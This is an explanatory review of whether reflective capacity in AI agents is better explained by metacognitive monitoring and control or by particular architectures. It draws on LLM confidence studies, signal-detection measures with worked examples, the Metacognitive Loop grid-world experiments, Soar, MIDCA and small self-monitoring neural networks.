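# Metacognition and Architecture as Explanations of Reflective Capacity in Artificial Agents

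## What the question is and how it can be tested

Reflective capacity is the ability of a system to assess its own reasoning or answers and to change what it does as a result. Psychologists study it in people under the name metacognition, or thinking about thinking. Around 2023, researchers began to use the same word for large language models, the text-predicting neural networks inside most current AI agents. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026), a survey of that work, found no settled definition of the term. Two competing accounts explain the ability either by self-monitoring and self-control, which many kinds of systems could have, or by how a particular system is built.

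An episode from August 2026 shows how hard it is to choose between the two explanations. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had a team of agents writing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. On the third morning, Claude was working on a step about the power-series expansions of modular functions when another agent pointed out a mistake. According to the log, Claude checked the point, agreed that the denominators were unbounded, and dropped its planned route, noting that the statement might still be true. The agents finished the proof in a little under two weeks, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

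Claude repaired the mistake but needed a second agent to spot it, and the log fits four explanations of why it changed course. Claude may have estimated how sound its own step was and acted on that estimate. Someone had also built a program that let a second agent object, and without that program Claude might have followed the bad route for hours. Anthropic may have trained the model to accept valid corrections. Or the model may have reproduced the way mathematicians write when someone corrects them, since it has processed a great deal of such writing. Most of what people see when an agent appears to reflect also fits all four explanations.

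### Monitoring and control

The definition uses only what an observer can record, because whether a system has reflective capacity should not depend on which of those explanations is true. The system must produce an assessment of its work, such as a stated confidence or a refusal to answer. That assessment must be related to whether the work is right, and the system's behaviour must change with it. A phrase like "let me double-check" does not count by itself. Liu and colleagues note that much of the AI literature applies the word "metacognition" to any loop of reflection and revision, which is looser than psychologists' usage.

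That usage owes much to the developmental psychologist John Flavell. His 1979 article distinguished metacognitive knowledge, which is what people know about themselves as thinkers and about tasks and strategies, from metacognitive experiences, such as the feeling halfway through a page that one has stopped following it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) rewrites this account as an algorithm. The task calls up relevant knowledge, a sense of difficulty determines the strategy, the strategy produces a result, and the result sets off a further feeling (this looks incomplete, say) that triggers a check. The findings of the check are added to the store of knowledge, and the cycle repeats until the goal is met. Writing out the algorithm revealed that Flavell had not explained where the earlier feelings are kept while the strategy runs, so the model has no record showing that five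 attempts have failed and it is time to give up.

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, supplied the diagram that most later work uses. They split thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which keeps a running model of the object level. Information that flows upward is monitoring. Information that flows downward is control, and it can start an action, keep it going or stop it. They compare the pair to the two ends of a telephone handset, one for listening and one for speaking. The arrangement is lopsided: the meta level has a model of the object level, and the object level has no model of the meta level. Their running example is a student revising for an exam, and the loop goes like this:

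1. The student sets a standard for each item, with an allowance for what she will forget before the exam.
2. She studies the item. This is the object level at work.
3. She judges how well she now knows it. This is monitoring.
4. She compares the judgement with the standard.
5. If the judgement meets the standard she stops. If it falls short she allots more time, picks a strategy from those she knows, and returns to the second step. This is control.

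The loop can run as drawn and still fail. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students were told to study each item until they were sure of perfect recall, but they then recalled only 49 per cent. They stopped studying when they judged that they were ready, and the judgement was wrong. Nelson and Narens suspected that people who make this judgement straight after studying may be relying on short-term memory, which is a poor guide to what they will remember a week later. Their preliminary results suggested that the judgement is more accurate after a short delay.

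They also describe two arrangements that fall outside the definition. In the first, a monitor can observe a process but not change it. In the second, two department heads discuss each other's departments, so information passes in both directions, but neither is the meta level of the other. The exchange between the two proof-writing agents looks somewhat like the second case, at least until Claude took the objection and applied it to its own plan.

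Language models that are allowed to decline a question offer a simpler loop. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence when they had to answer, then gave them the same questions with the option to decline. The earlier confidence predicted which questions they declined, as if each model compared it with a threshold. Raising the confidence signal inside one model made it decline less often, and lowering the signal made it decline more often. This intervention distinguishes control from a correlation between low confidence and declining.

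### What "architecture" can mean

The word has three uses in this literature, and a claim that holds for one can fail for another.

Architecture can mean the type of network. The transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. A recurrent network feeds its own state back into itself and can repeat this as many times as the task requires. The claim that reflection requires recurrence is about architecture in this sense.

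"Architecture" can also mean a set of cognitive modules, which is the older use. Researchers who model the mind as a whole build programs with separate parts for memory, perception and action, and some add a part that monitors the rest. According to a survey cited by *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), only about a third of these designs include metacognition. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) uses "metacognitive architecture" in much the same way, for a system in which one component flags likely errors and another corrects them.

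Lastly, "architecture" can mean the scaffold, the program around a language model that gives it tools, memory and loops, turning it into an agent. The software that let one Claude agent read another's work is an example. An engineer can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon without changing any of the network's weights.

Authors move easily between these uses of "architecture." Oh and Gobet apply the term to a model that writes an answer and then verifies it, though a few lines of scaffold can produce that loop. Liu and colleagues use the same term for a modified transformer and a two-tier training procedure. This matters because a component's value can depend on the system around it. Shakarian cites a system for correcting mathematical translations whose error detector had a precision of 0.488, meaning that fewer than half of its alarms were right. The system still reached an overall accuracy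 of 0.877 because an alarm only sent the problem on to a stronger model. The same detector might well have done harm if the system had responded to its alarms differently.

### Two explanations and their rivals

According to the metacognitive explanation, monitoring and control account for reflective capacity in any system that carries them out. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) take a position of this sort in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*. They define metacognition by what it does, without requiring consciousness, and count very different procedures as instances of it: reasoning written out before an answer, repeated revision of a draft, and outside modules that retrieve evidence or verify claims. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Kumaran and colleagues similarly describe what their models compute without saying how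 a transformer does it.

If metacognition rather than architecture explains reflective capacity, then corrupting a system's monitoring signal, or cutting the signal's link to behaviour, should reduce that capacity even when the architecture stays the same. Changing the architecture should make little difference as long as the signal stays equally accurate and the system uses it equally well.

According to the architectural explanation, reflective capacity depends on a particular configuration, such as recurrence or a dedicated monitoring module. Language models that start down a poor line of reasoning seldom recover, which lowers accuracy by roughly 20 per cent. Oh and Gobet, who give one version of this explanation, suggest that this is partly because the models have no monitoring stage before they start writing. They ran no experiments, so this is only a hypothesis, though its mechanism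 is plausible. The architectural explanation predicts the opposite results to the metacognitive one. Adding or removing the component should switch the capacity on or off, even between systems with the same training and the same skill at the task. In a system that lacks the component, better prompts or more practice at self-assessment should soon stop producing gains.

Both experiments are hard to control. Replacing a transformer with a recurrent network means training a new network, which will differ in skill as well as design. Scaffolds are easier to vary because the network inside can stay fixed. A more basic worry is that a monitoring loop is itself part of the architecture, so the two cannot be varied separately.

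Even a clean result may have another cause, most obviously training. A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers then use post-training to make it an assistant or a reasoner, so two models with the same architecture can have very different habits. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison within the Llama 3 family in which the post-trained model made slightly less efficient use of its confidence than the base model, mostly on science questions. If training produces the behaviour by improving the model's monitoring, it explains how the metacognition arose, so it is a rival to the metacognitive explanation only when it produces the behaviour in some other way.

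Scale is another possible explanation, since larger models tend to do better on metacognitive tests and may simply be better at everything. Liu and colleagues consider the evidence thin because most of it comes from either models with fewer than nine billion parameters or commercial models of undisclosed size. The trend also has exceptions, since in some families of reasoning models the smallest is best at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

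A language model could also be imitating reflection. Its training data contain an enormous number of examples of people noticing their mistakes, and it could reproduce this kind of prose without making any estimate of its own. Transcripts are almost useless for ruling this out, because a good imitation would read like real reflection. A more useful test is whether the model's confidence and answers shift in the right direction after the reflective text. In some of the studies in Liu and colleagues' survey, reflective passages barely changed the model's confidence.

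### First-order processes and second-order representations

A system that gives sensible confidence ratings may still have no representation of itself. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) shows why with a model simple enough to calculate by hand.

An observer has to say whether something is moving left ($d=-1$) or right ($d=1$). The observer receives a noisy number $X_{act}$, scattered around $d$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and answers "right" if it is above zero and "left" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the answer is correct, given the evidence the observer has at that point.

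In the first-order version the same number supplies both the answer and the confidence. With the two directions equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X_{act}|/\sigma^2}}$$

This expression rises as the evidence moves away from zero, so the observer is more confident on clear trials and more often right on them, which looks like self-knowledge. But the expression never falls below one half, because evidence that favoured the other answer would have produced that answer. A first-order observer can therefore be very unsure, but it can never conclude that it has just made an error.

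Fleming and Daw's postdecisional version lets more evidence arrive after the answer. With $\sigma=1$ and a first reading of 0.2, the observer answers "right" with a confidence of 0.60. If a second reading is −1.0, confidence in that answer falls to 0.17. The observer has caught an error just by looking at the stimulus again. A language model that writes an answer and then rereads it seems to be in roughly this position.

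In the second-order version, confidence rests on a separate number, $X_{conf}$, which is correlated with $X_{act}$ but not identical to it. The observer combines $X_{conf}$ with the action it took to infer what state its own decision process must have been in. Mathematically, this is the same calculation one would make about another person's choice, and it makes the observer's own action a piece of evidence. In one simulation, $X_{conf}$ was exactly neutral, but confidence was still around 0.7 because the observer's actions are usually reliable. Fleming and Daw found support for the second-order version in an experiment with anagrams, where people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when they gave it after deciding than when they gave it before.

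All three versions produce confidence that rises with the strength of the evidence on correct trials and falls with it on errors, so this pattern, though often cited as a sign of insight, does not distinguish between them. Error detection rules out only the plain first-order version. Only the influence of an agent's own actions on its confidence specifically favours the second-order version.

The model also gives the architectural explanation limited support. As the correlation between the two numbers approaches 1 and their noise becomes equal, the second-order version reduces to the first-order one and error detection disappears. So a system that detects its own errors needs some separation between producing an answer and rating it. Fleming and Daw don't specify what form this separation must take. Parallel pathways would be enough, as would reading the same activity at a later moment or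 reading a noisy copy of it.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a stricter standard for language models. A second-order representation must be about another internal state, not merely vary with it. A network that labels film reviews as positive or negative uses its own activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input), but nobody calls that introspection. Similarly, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold could be right every time without monitoring the activations as internal states. The authors contrast this rule with reflection in programming, where a program can obtain a description of its own values and act on it. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two, so a test needs an experiment in which they would behave differently and, ultimately, evidence about the model's internal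 organisation.

This standard is stricter than reflective capacity requires. An agent that follows the threshold rule and stops work whenever the message appears assesses its own processing and changes what it does.

### Privileged access

Second-order representation is often confused with privileged access, which is information a system has about itself that an outside observer could not get from the system's inputs and outputs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example, since people know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour.

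For language models, the natural comparison is with a second model given the same text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) endorses a definition by Song and colleagues, on which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues asked models to judge whether their own text was generated at a high or a low temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. The models did no better than other models judging the same text. By contrast, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews several such experiments, calls the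 results mixed.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a lightweight notion of introspection that does not require privileged access, partly because philosophers dispute whether humans have it. The drawback is that a model could then introspect by reading its own transcript, which anyone else could also read.

A model can have one of these properties without the other. Singh and colleagues point out that Binder's model may have predicted its behaviour by running through what it would do. This would use the model's internal processes, so its access would be privileged, but it would not need to represent its own states. An agent can also correct itself with neither property, for example by rereading its proof and finding a gap using only the written text.

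### Measures, with a worked example

Calibration is the most familiar measure of confidence. A system is well calibrated if it is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. The usual score, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Kumaran and colleagues note that the standard rescaling of a model's confidence can correct its calibration without changing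 AUROC, because it preserves the ranking of the answers.

Another measure is type-2 d′. ("Type 1" refers to the task and "type 2" to judgements about one's performance on it.) Let $H$ be the share of right answers given with confidence and $F$ the share of wrong answers given with confidence. Then

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve.

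Imagine two agents that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. After each answer they report only "confident" or "unsure".

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident when right | 60 of 70 | 49 of 70 |
| Confident when wrong | 6 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Type-2 d′ | 1.91 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy if it answers only when confident | 60 of 66 (91%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| Final score if an infallible expert takes the unsure ones | 94 | 79 |

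For Agent A, $H$ is 0.857 and $F$ is 0.20, which gives 1.07 + 0.84, or 1.91. For Agent B, both are 0.70, so the difference is zero. Ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish the two agents.

Calibration may not distinguish Agents A and B either. Suppose Agent A uses "confident" to mean a 91 per cent chance of being correct and "unsure" to mean 29 per cent, while Agent B uses both words to mean 70 per cent. If these figures match how often their answers are correct, both agents are perfectly calibrated, with an error of zero, even though Agent B's reports carry no information about which answers to trust.

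Sensitivity tends to rise with skill at the task, and meta-d′ attempts to correct for this. It is the task sensitivity, or d′, that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A value of 1 means that confidence uses all the information behind the answers, and a lower value means that it uses only some of it. Psychologists call this metacognitive efficiency. *Skill and self-knowledge*, a study of why unskilled people overrate themselves, treats it as the quality of the metacognitive processing itself, as distinct from the amount of information available to it. The correction can make a large difference. Liu and colleagues cite one comparison of language models in which AUROC and M-ratio ranked the models in exactly opposite orders.

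M-ratios above 1 are possible, and Agent A may have one. If its questions had two options each and it had no bias towards either, a score of 70 per cent corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05. Its confidence ratings match those of an ideal observer with a d′ of about 3.1, so its M-ratio is close to 3. When Agent A is unsure, it is right on only 10 of 34 questions, which is below chance, and reversing all 34 answers would raise its score to 84. By Fleming and Daw's argument, a first-order process cannot produce this pattern, so the confidence ratings must draw on some information that the answers did not. If each question had four options, however, 29 per cent would be above chance and a first-order process could produce the same figures, so the conclusions a test can support may depend on its format.

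These measures are even harder to apply to open-ended work, because they usually need fixed response options or an outside judge of correctness. They also don't measure control. Agent A reaches 91 per cent only because it acts on its confidence. If it answered all 100 questions however confident it was, it would score 70, the same as Agent B, and its type-2 d′ would still be 1.91.

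## Symbolic agents with a separate monitoring component

Engineers who build an agent from explicit rules and plans can add a monitor without changing anything else, then measure the difference it makes. Michael Anderson, Don Perlis and colleagues in Maryland spent much of the 2000s doing this with a design they called the Metacognitive Loop. They wanted to fix brittleness, the tendency of AI systems to fail completely when something happens that their designers did not foresee. Anderson and Perlis's *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005) describes two machines that had no means of detecting that something was wrong. A robot vehicle met a fence it could not see and kept trying to drive through it, and a satellite turned away from Earth on command and so could no longer receive the command to turn back.

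The loop runs alongside a host, which is the agent that does the actual task. It has three steps:

1. Note. The loop compares events with stored expectations, such as steady forward movement, and registers any mismatch as an anomaly.
2. Assess. It estimates how serious the anomaly is and what probably caused it.
3. Guide. It picks a response, has the host carry it out, and checks whether the trouble stops. If no specific remedy fits, it falls back on general ones, such as asking for help, trial and error, or giving up.

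Most of the expectations concern the system's own performance. Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) argue in *The metacognitive loop I* that nobody can list in advance every feature of the world that might matter, but a system has only a few measures of performance, and harmful changes will show up in them. They acknowledge that the loop will miss a large new reward that appears somewhere the agent has learned to avoid, because the agent's performance stays the same.

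They also work out when a loop improves performance overall. Suppose that over some period it catches $D$ real problems, each of which recovers $V$ in performance when caught, and raises $F$ false alarms, each of which lowers performance by $I$. Ignoring the computation the loop uses, it helps when $DV > FI$.

### The grid-world experiments

The team's most detailed test used Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward. The learner moved around a grid of 8 by 8 squares with a reward in each of two opposite corners. It kept a table of how much reward it could expect from each move in each square, and after every move it corrected one entry:

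$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for making move $a$ in square $s$, and $s'$ is the square where the learner ends up. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.5, and the discount $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less, was 0.9. The learner chose the best move in its table 95 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise.

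After the learner had made 10,000 moves, enough to learn a good policy, the experimenters abruptly changed the values of the two rewards. For example, a corner that had given a reward of 10 might now give −10, or the reverse. They tried 22 such changes, with 20 runs of each, and let the learner make another 10,000 moves in each run. They scored it by its average reward per move, as a fraction of the best average possible in that world.

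They rated the severity of each change with a formula:

$$D_p = \frac{T}{16} + 3V^{+} + V^{-}$$

$T$ is the number of squares where the best direction changes, $V^{+}$ is the number of penalties that became rewards, and $V^{-}$ is the number of rewards that became penalties. Swapping 10 and −10 reverses the best direction in all 64 squares, so it rates 4 + 3 + 1, or 8. Swapping 19 and 21 rates zero because the old policy is still good.

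The standard learner tended to score lower after more severe changes, with a correlation of −0.85 between severity and score. A penalty that has become a reward is especially hard to find because the learner's policy still avoids it. Even from a square next to the corner where the reward is, the learner will enter only if it makes a random move in the right direction, a chance of about 1 in 80.

Anderson and colleagues then gave the same learner several versions of the loop. The simple version reacted when an expected reward failed to arrive three times in a row. The sensitive version detected three kinds of anomaly: an unexpected reward, a wait for reward three times longer than usual, and a fall in average reward to 85 per cent of the expected level. Two more versions used the same sensitive detector but responded by exploring. The sophisticated version scored each anomaly and chose its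 response based on the total score.

| Version | Response after three anomalies | Score, all 10,000 moves | Score, last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple loop | Discard the policy and start again | 0.545 | not given |
| Sensitive loop | Discard the policy and start again | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | Move at random 80% of the time for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
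| Decaying exploration | Start at 80% random and fall to 5% over 2,000 moves | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated loop | Discard or explore, depending on severity | 0.567 | not given |

The best version beat the standard learner by only about 7 per cent on average across all 22 changes. But the simple loop helped more when the change was more severe (the correlation was 0.79), and it did harm after mild changes because it threw away a policy that still worked.

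The sensitive loop and the two exploring versions have identical monitoring and differ only in control. Their scores over the full period range from 0.510 to 0.546, and the standard learner's score falls within that range. Accurate detection was therefore worse than no detection when the response hurt performance enough, at least over 10,000 moves. The exploring learners were scoring higher than the others by the last 2,000 moves, so a longer experiment might have produced a different ranking.

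The sophisticated loop's grading explains both its success and its main weakness. A penalty where the learner expected a large reward scored 4, and a long wait or a fall in average reward scored 2. The learner discarded its policy when the total exceeded 7. A learner that had detected only dwindling rewards would reach a total of 6, so it would explore more when it should have started again. Anderson and colleagues found that this version could do worse than the sensitive loop after severe changes, because the learner had seen too little of the new environment to judge how much had changed. They report that the sophisticated loop matched or beat the standard learner at every level of severity. In *The Metacognitive Loop*, a later account, Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues mention some underperformance after mid-range changes.

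These experiments did not include a learner that discarded its policy at random moments, or one that always explored more, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from detecting the change. Q-learning also eventually recovers on its own, so the loop ought to matter more for an agent that has stopped learning, but this study did not include one.

The published scores with the loop are all for Q-learning, although later summaries can give the impression that it improved three kinds of learner. Anderson and colleagues ran similar experiments with two related algorithms, SARSA and prioritized sweeping, and found that the changes hurt both algorithms' performance in much the same way. They reasonably inferred, but did not show, that the loop would help these algorithms equally.

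### Other hosts and what each one needed

The team added the loop to host systems very unlike a Q-learner, and each needed its own preparation. One was TRAINS-96, a dialogue program for directing trains. If a user asked it to send the Boston train to New York, then said no and repeated the request, the original program sent the same train again. With the loop, the program treated the repetition as a contradiction, concluded that it might have picked the wrong train, and chose another. This required the researchers to store every step by which the program turned the user's words into an action.

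ALFRED, a later dialogue system, could ask what an unfamiliar word meant. This required a new way of representing language that stored a word's spelling, its meaning and the thing it referred to separately. A program that stores all three as one item cannot register that it has only a word's spelling. Both dialogue systems relied on active logic, a form of reasoning in which every inference takes a step of time. When a belief and its negation are both present at one step, the program adds a statement at the next step that they conflict, and it can reason about that statement like any other.

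For a robot navigator controlled by a neural network, the monitoring component recorded collisions and their circumstances, then restarted the network with different weights or retrained it on selected inputs. Anderson and Perlis report that the navigator learned faster and behaved better while training. In the tank game Bolo, the component monitored a planner that had no plan for dealing with hostile gun emplacements, called pillboxes, and whose main expectation was that its tank would survive. After the tank was destroyed, the component compared past successes with failures and found that only pillboxes with intact armour had destroyed the tank. It then ranked the available actions by how likely they were to reduce a pillbox's armour and tried them until it discovered that shooting worked. The recovery is impressive, but Haidarian and colleagues describe a single case and give no success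 rate.

The team later tried to replace these custom additions with a general module. *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (Schmill, Oates and colleagues, 2008) divides the module's knowledge into three linked networks of concepts, which cover signs of trouble, types of failure and kinds of response. When a reward is missing in the grid world, the module raises the probability it assigns to the sign "reward not received", and therefore to a sensor fault or an outdated model. An outdated model is linked to two responses, rebuilding the table and exploring more. The module weighs the resources each remedy would take against its chance of working. If the chosen remedy fails, the module lowers its estimate for that remedy and recalculates. The network of failure types lets the module represent several possible causes of one sign, which an earlier version could not do because it linked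 signs directly to responses.

A host's designer must still declare its sensors, its actions, their costs and its initial expectations. The designer must also tell the module, for example, whether the host uses reinforcement learning, so that the module considers the relevant remedies. Haidarian and colleagues describe the connection as basically plug-and-play and say that an existing host usually needs no extensive modification. That may be true of the connection, but the dialogue systems show that a host may have to record a lot of information before connecting it is useful.

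### What the loop says about the two explanations

The range of hosts favours the metacognitive explanation. Comparing outcomes with expectations and acting on the difference seems to have helped a table of rewards, a neural network and a logical reasoner, which have almost no machinery in common. The grid-world scores also support this explanation, since changing how the learner used the monitoring signal was enough to turn a gain into a loss. However, the team mostly reused a plan for building a monitoring loop, so there is little evidence that one finished module can serve such different hosts without much rewriting.

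The architectural explanation also has a good case because, as it predicts, the same Q-learner recovered less well from severe changes without the extra component. Much of the intelligence in the component came from its designers, who chose what to monitor, how many anomalies should trigger a response and how long to wait afterwards. Anderson and Perlis describe the loop itself as an exception, a module that does not adapt in a system where nearly everything else can. Newer designs still depend on their designers. Rao and Advani (2026), in *AI Training Manager*, use a language model to supervise two kinds of training run but still give it separate written guidance for each.

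Adding the module also adds the monitoring, so the experiments alone don't separate their effects. Schmill and colleagues concede that a programmer could easily have anticipated all the metacognition in the grid world and written it directly into the learner, which would then behave the same way without a separate module. So the learner needs to keep expectations and count violations somewhere, but the experiments give no reason to think this requires a separate component.

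The Q-learning formula already contains a comparison of this kind. The quantity in brackets is the difference between what the learner expected and what it got, and ordinary Q-learning uses it to correct a single entry in the table. The loop uses similar differences to decide whether to keep the whole table. This is metacognitive in the sense used here because it evaluates the learner's own policy, though it is only a small step beyond ordinary learning. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a similar step, using a measure of internal stability to decide how much a learner should rely on its own learning.

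### Soar and MIDCA

Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began building in the early 1980s, has no separate monitor. A Soar agent repeatedly chooses an operator, which is a step it could take next. Its rules propose operators and set preferences among them. If the rules leave two operators tied or propose none, the agent reaches an impasse, and Soar automatically creates a subgoal to resolve it.

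Suppose an agent can go left or right and has no rule that favours either. In the subgoal, it might imagine taking each route and compare the results, using the same rules and memories it uses for everything else. Once it has a preference, the subgoal disappears and the agent moves. Soar then compiles the reasoning into a new rule, so the agent can choose immediately the next time it meets that situation.

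The impasse is a form of monitoring because it registers that the agent lacks the knowledge to proceed. Impasse detection is built into the architecture, while resolving an impasse depends on what the agent knows. This mechanism is good at detecting gaps in knowledge but poor at detecting mistakes. An agent with a firm, mistaken preference for the left-hand route never reaches an impasse, and it will keep going left unless some other rule checks the outcome. The robot at the fence had that sort of problem, since it had a definite idea of what to do next.

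MIDCA, the Metacognitive, Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture, keeps the two levels separate but gives them similar structures. *Self-adjusting autonomous systems* (Cox and Perlis, 2011) introduced it to apply the loop's principles at both levels. The lower cycle perceives the world, interprets it, sets goals, plans and acts. The upper cycle goes through corresponding stages, but it perceives a record of the lower cycle's reasoning, and its actions change that reasoning. For instance, if the planner keeps failing to find a plan, the upper cycle can treat the failure as an event that needs explaining and adopt the goal of fixing it.

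In *MIDCA*, Cox et al. tested how the architecture generates new goals after surprises and described a similarity between the choices it makes at the two levels. Caro et al. (2019) found the same similarity in much of the field, including the Metacognitive Loop. If similar stages can serve both levels, monitoring may not need a special kind of processing. The upper cycle still needs access to a record of the lower one, and providing that record is an architectural decision.

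### A module or a learned skill

Designers of cognitive architectures disagree about how much they must add to get metacognition. The argument now centres on the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of what many of them think a humanlike mind contains. The model has a working memory, long-term memories for facts and for skills, and systems for perception and movement. Skills are rules that respond to the contents of working memory.

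In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and Stocco (2025) suggest a small addition. Working memory would also hold explicit descriptions of the agent's own abilities and processes, and the agent would reason about them with the machinery it already has. The architecture would have to supply new information, but it would not need a monitoring module. Shakarian mentions a parallel set of conjectures for extending ACT-R, an architecture that psychologists use to model human thinking.

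Conway-Smith's dissertation, *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), extends a theory of how practice builds skill, which the psychologists Paul Fitts and John Anderson developed for abilities such as typing or solving equations. A beginner follows explicit instructions, slowly and with effort. Practice turns the instructions into if-then rules that eventually run automatically. Conway-Smith argues that people learn to monitor and control their thinking in largely the same way. A student might begin by reminding herself to stop after each page and summarise it, and months later find that she stops without deciding to whenever the text no longer makes sense.

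The two proposals are partly compatible, since a rule about one's own thinking needs something in working memory to respond to. They differ over where the ability to reflect comes from. Laird and colleagues emphasize making descriptions of the agent's processing available. Conway-Smith puts more weight on what the agent does with such information after long practice, but accepts that some metacognitive processes are innate in humans and that engineers will have to build them into machines.

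Conway-Smith also defines metacognitive control more narrowly than most of this literature, as control that serves a goal about the mind itself, such as steadier attention. Regulating one's thinking to achieve something in the world counts only as cognitive control. The grid-world loop is not metacognitive by that definition, because it resets the policy to collect more reward. The camps therefore disagree partly about which behaviour they are trying to explain.

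Conway-Smith cites decades of studies in which people's metacognition improved with training, but this does not by itself show that monitoring is a skill, because a built-in module could also improve if experience adjusted its settings. The pattern of improvement would be more informative. A newly learned skill should suffer when a person does something else at the same time, and suffer less as it becomes automatic, whereas a separate module with its own resources should be largely unaffected from the start. Learned monitoring rules should also transfer best to tasks where the same rules apply, while a general module should work on an unfamiliar task as soon as it has suitable expectations.

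Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that people with frontal lobe injuries struggle when a word they have learned to apply to big things starts to mean small ones, and they take this as a sign that metacognition has specialised machinery. This is weak evidence for a module because the frontal lobes have many other functions. An injury that damaged monitoring across many tasks but left performance on those tasks intact would be stronger evidence. If monitoring is a skill, damage to the general ability to learn procedures should make it harder to acquire both new monitoring habits and new motor habits.

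The experiment is easier to run in artificial agents. An engineer could give the Q-learner a running count of recent surprises, let it choose to discard its policy, and train it through thousands of changes in reward. If it learned when to start again and matched the hand-built loop's 0.567, the separate module would be a convenience for the designer. If it still needed hand-set thresholds no matter how long it trained, the case for building them in would be stronger. Anderson and Perlis found the idea of a trainable loop intriguing but left it for later work.

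## Small neural networks that represent their own uncertainty

The Maryland researchers chose by hand what their loop should monitor. A neural network can instead learn what to monitor if researchers feed it another network's internal states and train it to bet on whether that network's answer is right. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) describes an early pair of such networks.

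Cleeremans and colleagues started from a limitation of ordinary networks. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to complete statements about the members of an English family and an Italian one, such as who Maria's husband is. Some of its internal units came to respond to nationality, although nobody had labelled it. The network could use that information only to complete more statements. To describe this limitation, Cleeremans and colleagues borrow Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith's distinction between knowledge in a system and knowledge for the system. A second network that takes the first one's states as its input could use the same knowledge for something else.

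### Networks that bet on another network's answers

In the first experiment, a network learned to recognise digits using 20 input units, 10 output units and 5 hidden units between them. A second network received the activations of the five hidden units and learned to reproduce those of all 35 units. After 50 to 100 passes through the ten digits, the second network's error had fallen further from its starting level than the first's. Cleeremans and colleagues conclude that the hidden units already held information that the first network could not yet use. The comparison slightly favours the second network, because five of the 35 values it had to produce were its own inputs.

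The second experiment introduced bets on whether a network had named a digit correctly. This first network had 7 inputs (one for each bar of a digital-watch numeral), 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. A second network passed those 100 hidden activations through 100 units of its own to two outputs, a high bet and a low bet. It was trained to choose the high bet when the first network was correct and the low bet otherwise.

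The share of good bets fell to chance by about the 40th pass through the digits, then rose again. The first network's changing accuracy probably explains most of this. If that network is right on a share $p$ of the digits, always betting low gives good bets on $1-p$ of them, and always betting high gives good bets on $p$. With ten digits, $p$ starts near 0.1, so a second network that only ever bet low would make good bets about 90 per cent of the time. By the 40th pass $p$ had reached 0.5, so the second network could beat chance only by distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and it could not do so. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that it then began to search for a real criterion. They may be right, but a switch from always betting low to always betting high would produce much the same curve.

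Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, gave the monitor a different signal. Their first network learned to reproduce its own input, and its most active output unit determined its answer. A comparator then subtracted each output from the matching input, and the second network learned to turn these differences into a bet. They aimed to reproduce experiments in which Persaud and colleagues had people bet on their own answers. One participant, GY, has blindsight, which means he can often locate objects in part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them.

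The researchers trained 15 pairs of networks on clear patterns, then tested them on those patterns and on noisier versions that simulated GY's faint stimuli. The last row of this table gives type-2 d′, calculated from the published percentages.

| | GY, faint | Networks, faint | GY, clear | Networks, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 78.5% | 90% | 80% |
| Good bets | 32% | 48.5% | 80% | 66% |
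| High bets when right | 16% | 37% | 80% | 63% |
| High bets when wrong | 23% | 9% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Type-2 d′ | −0.25 | 0.99 | 1.68 | 1.09 |

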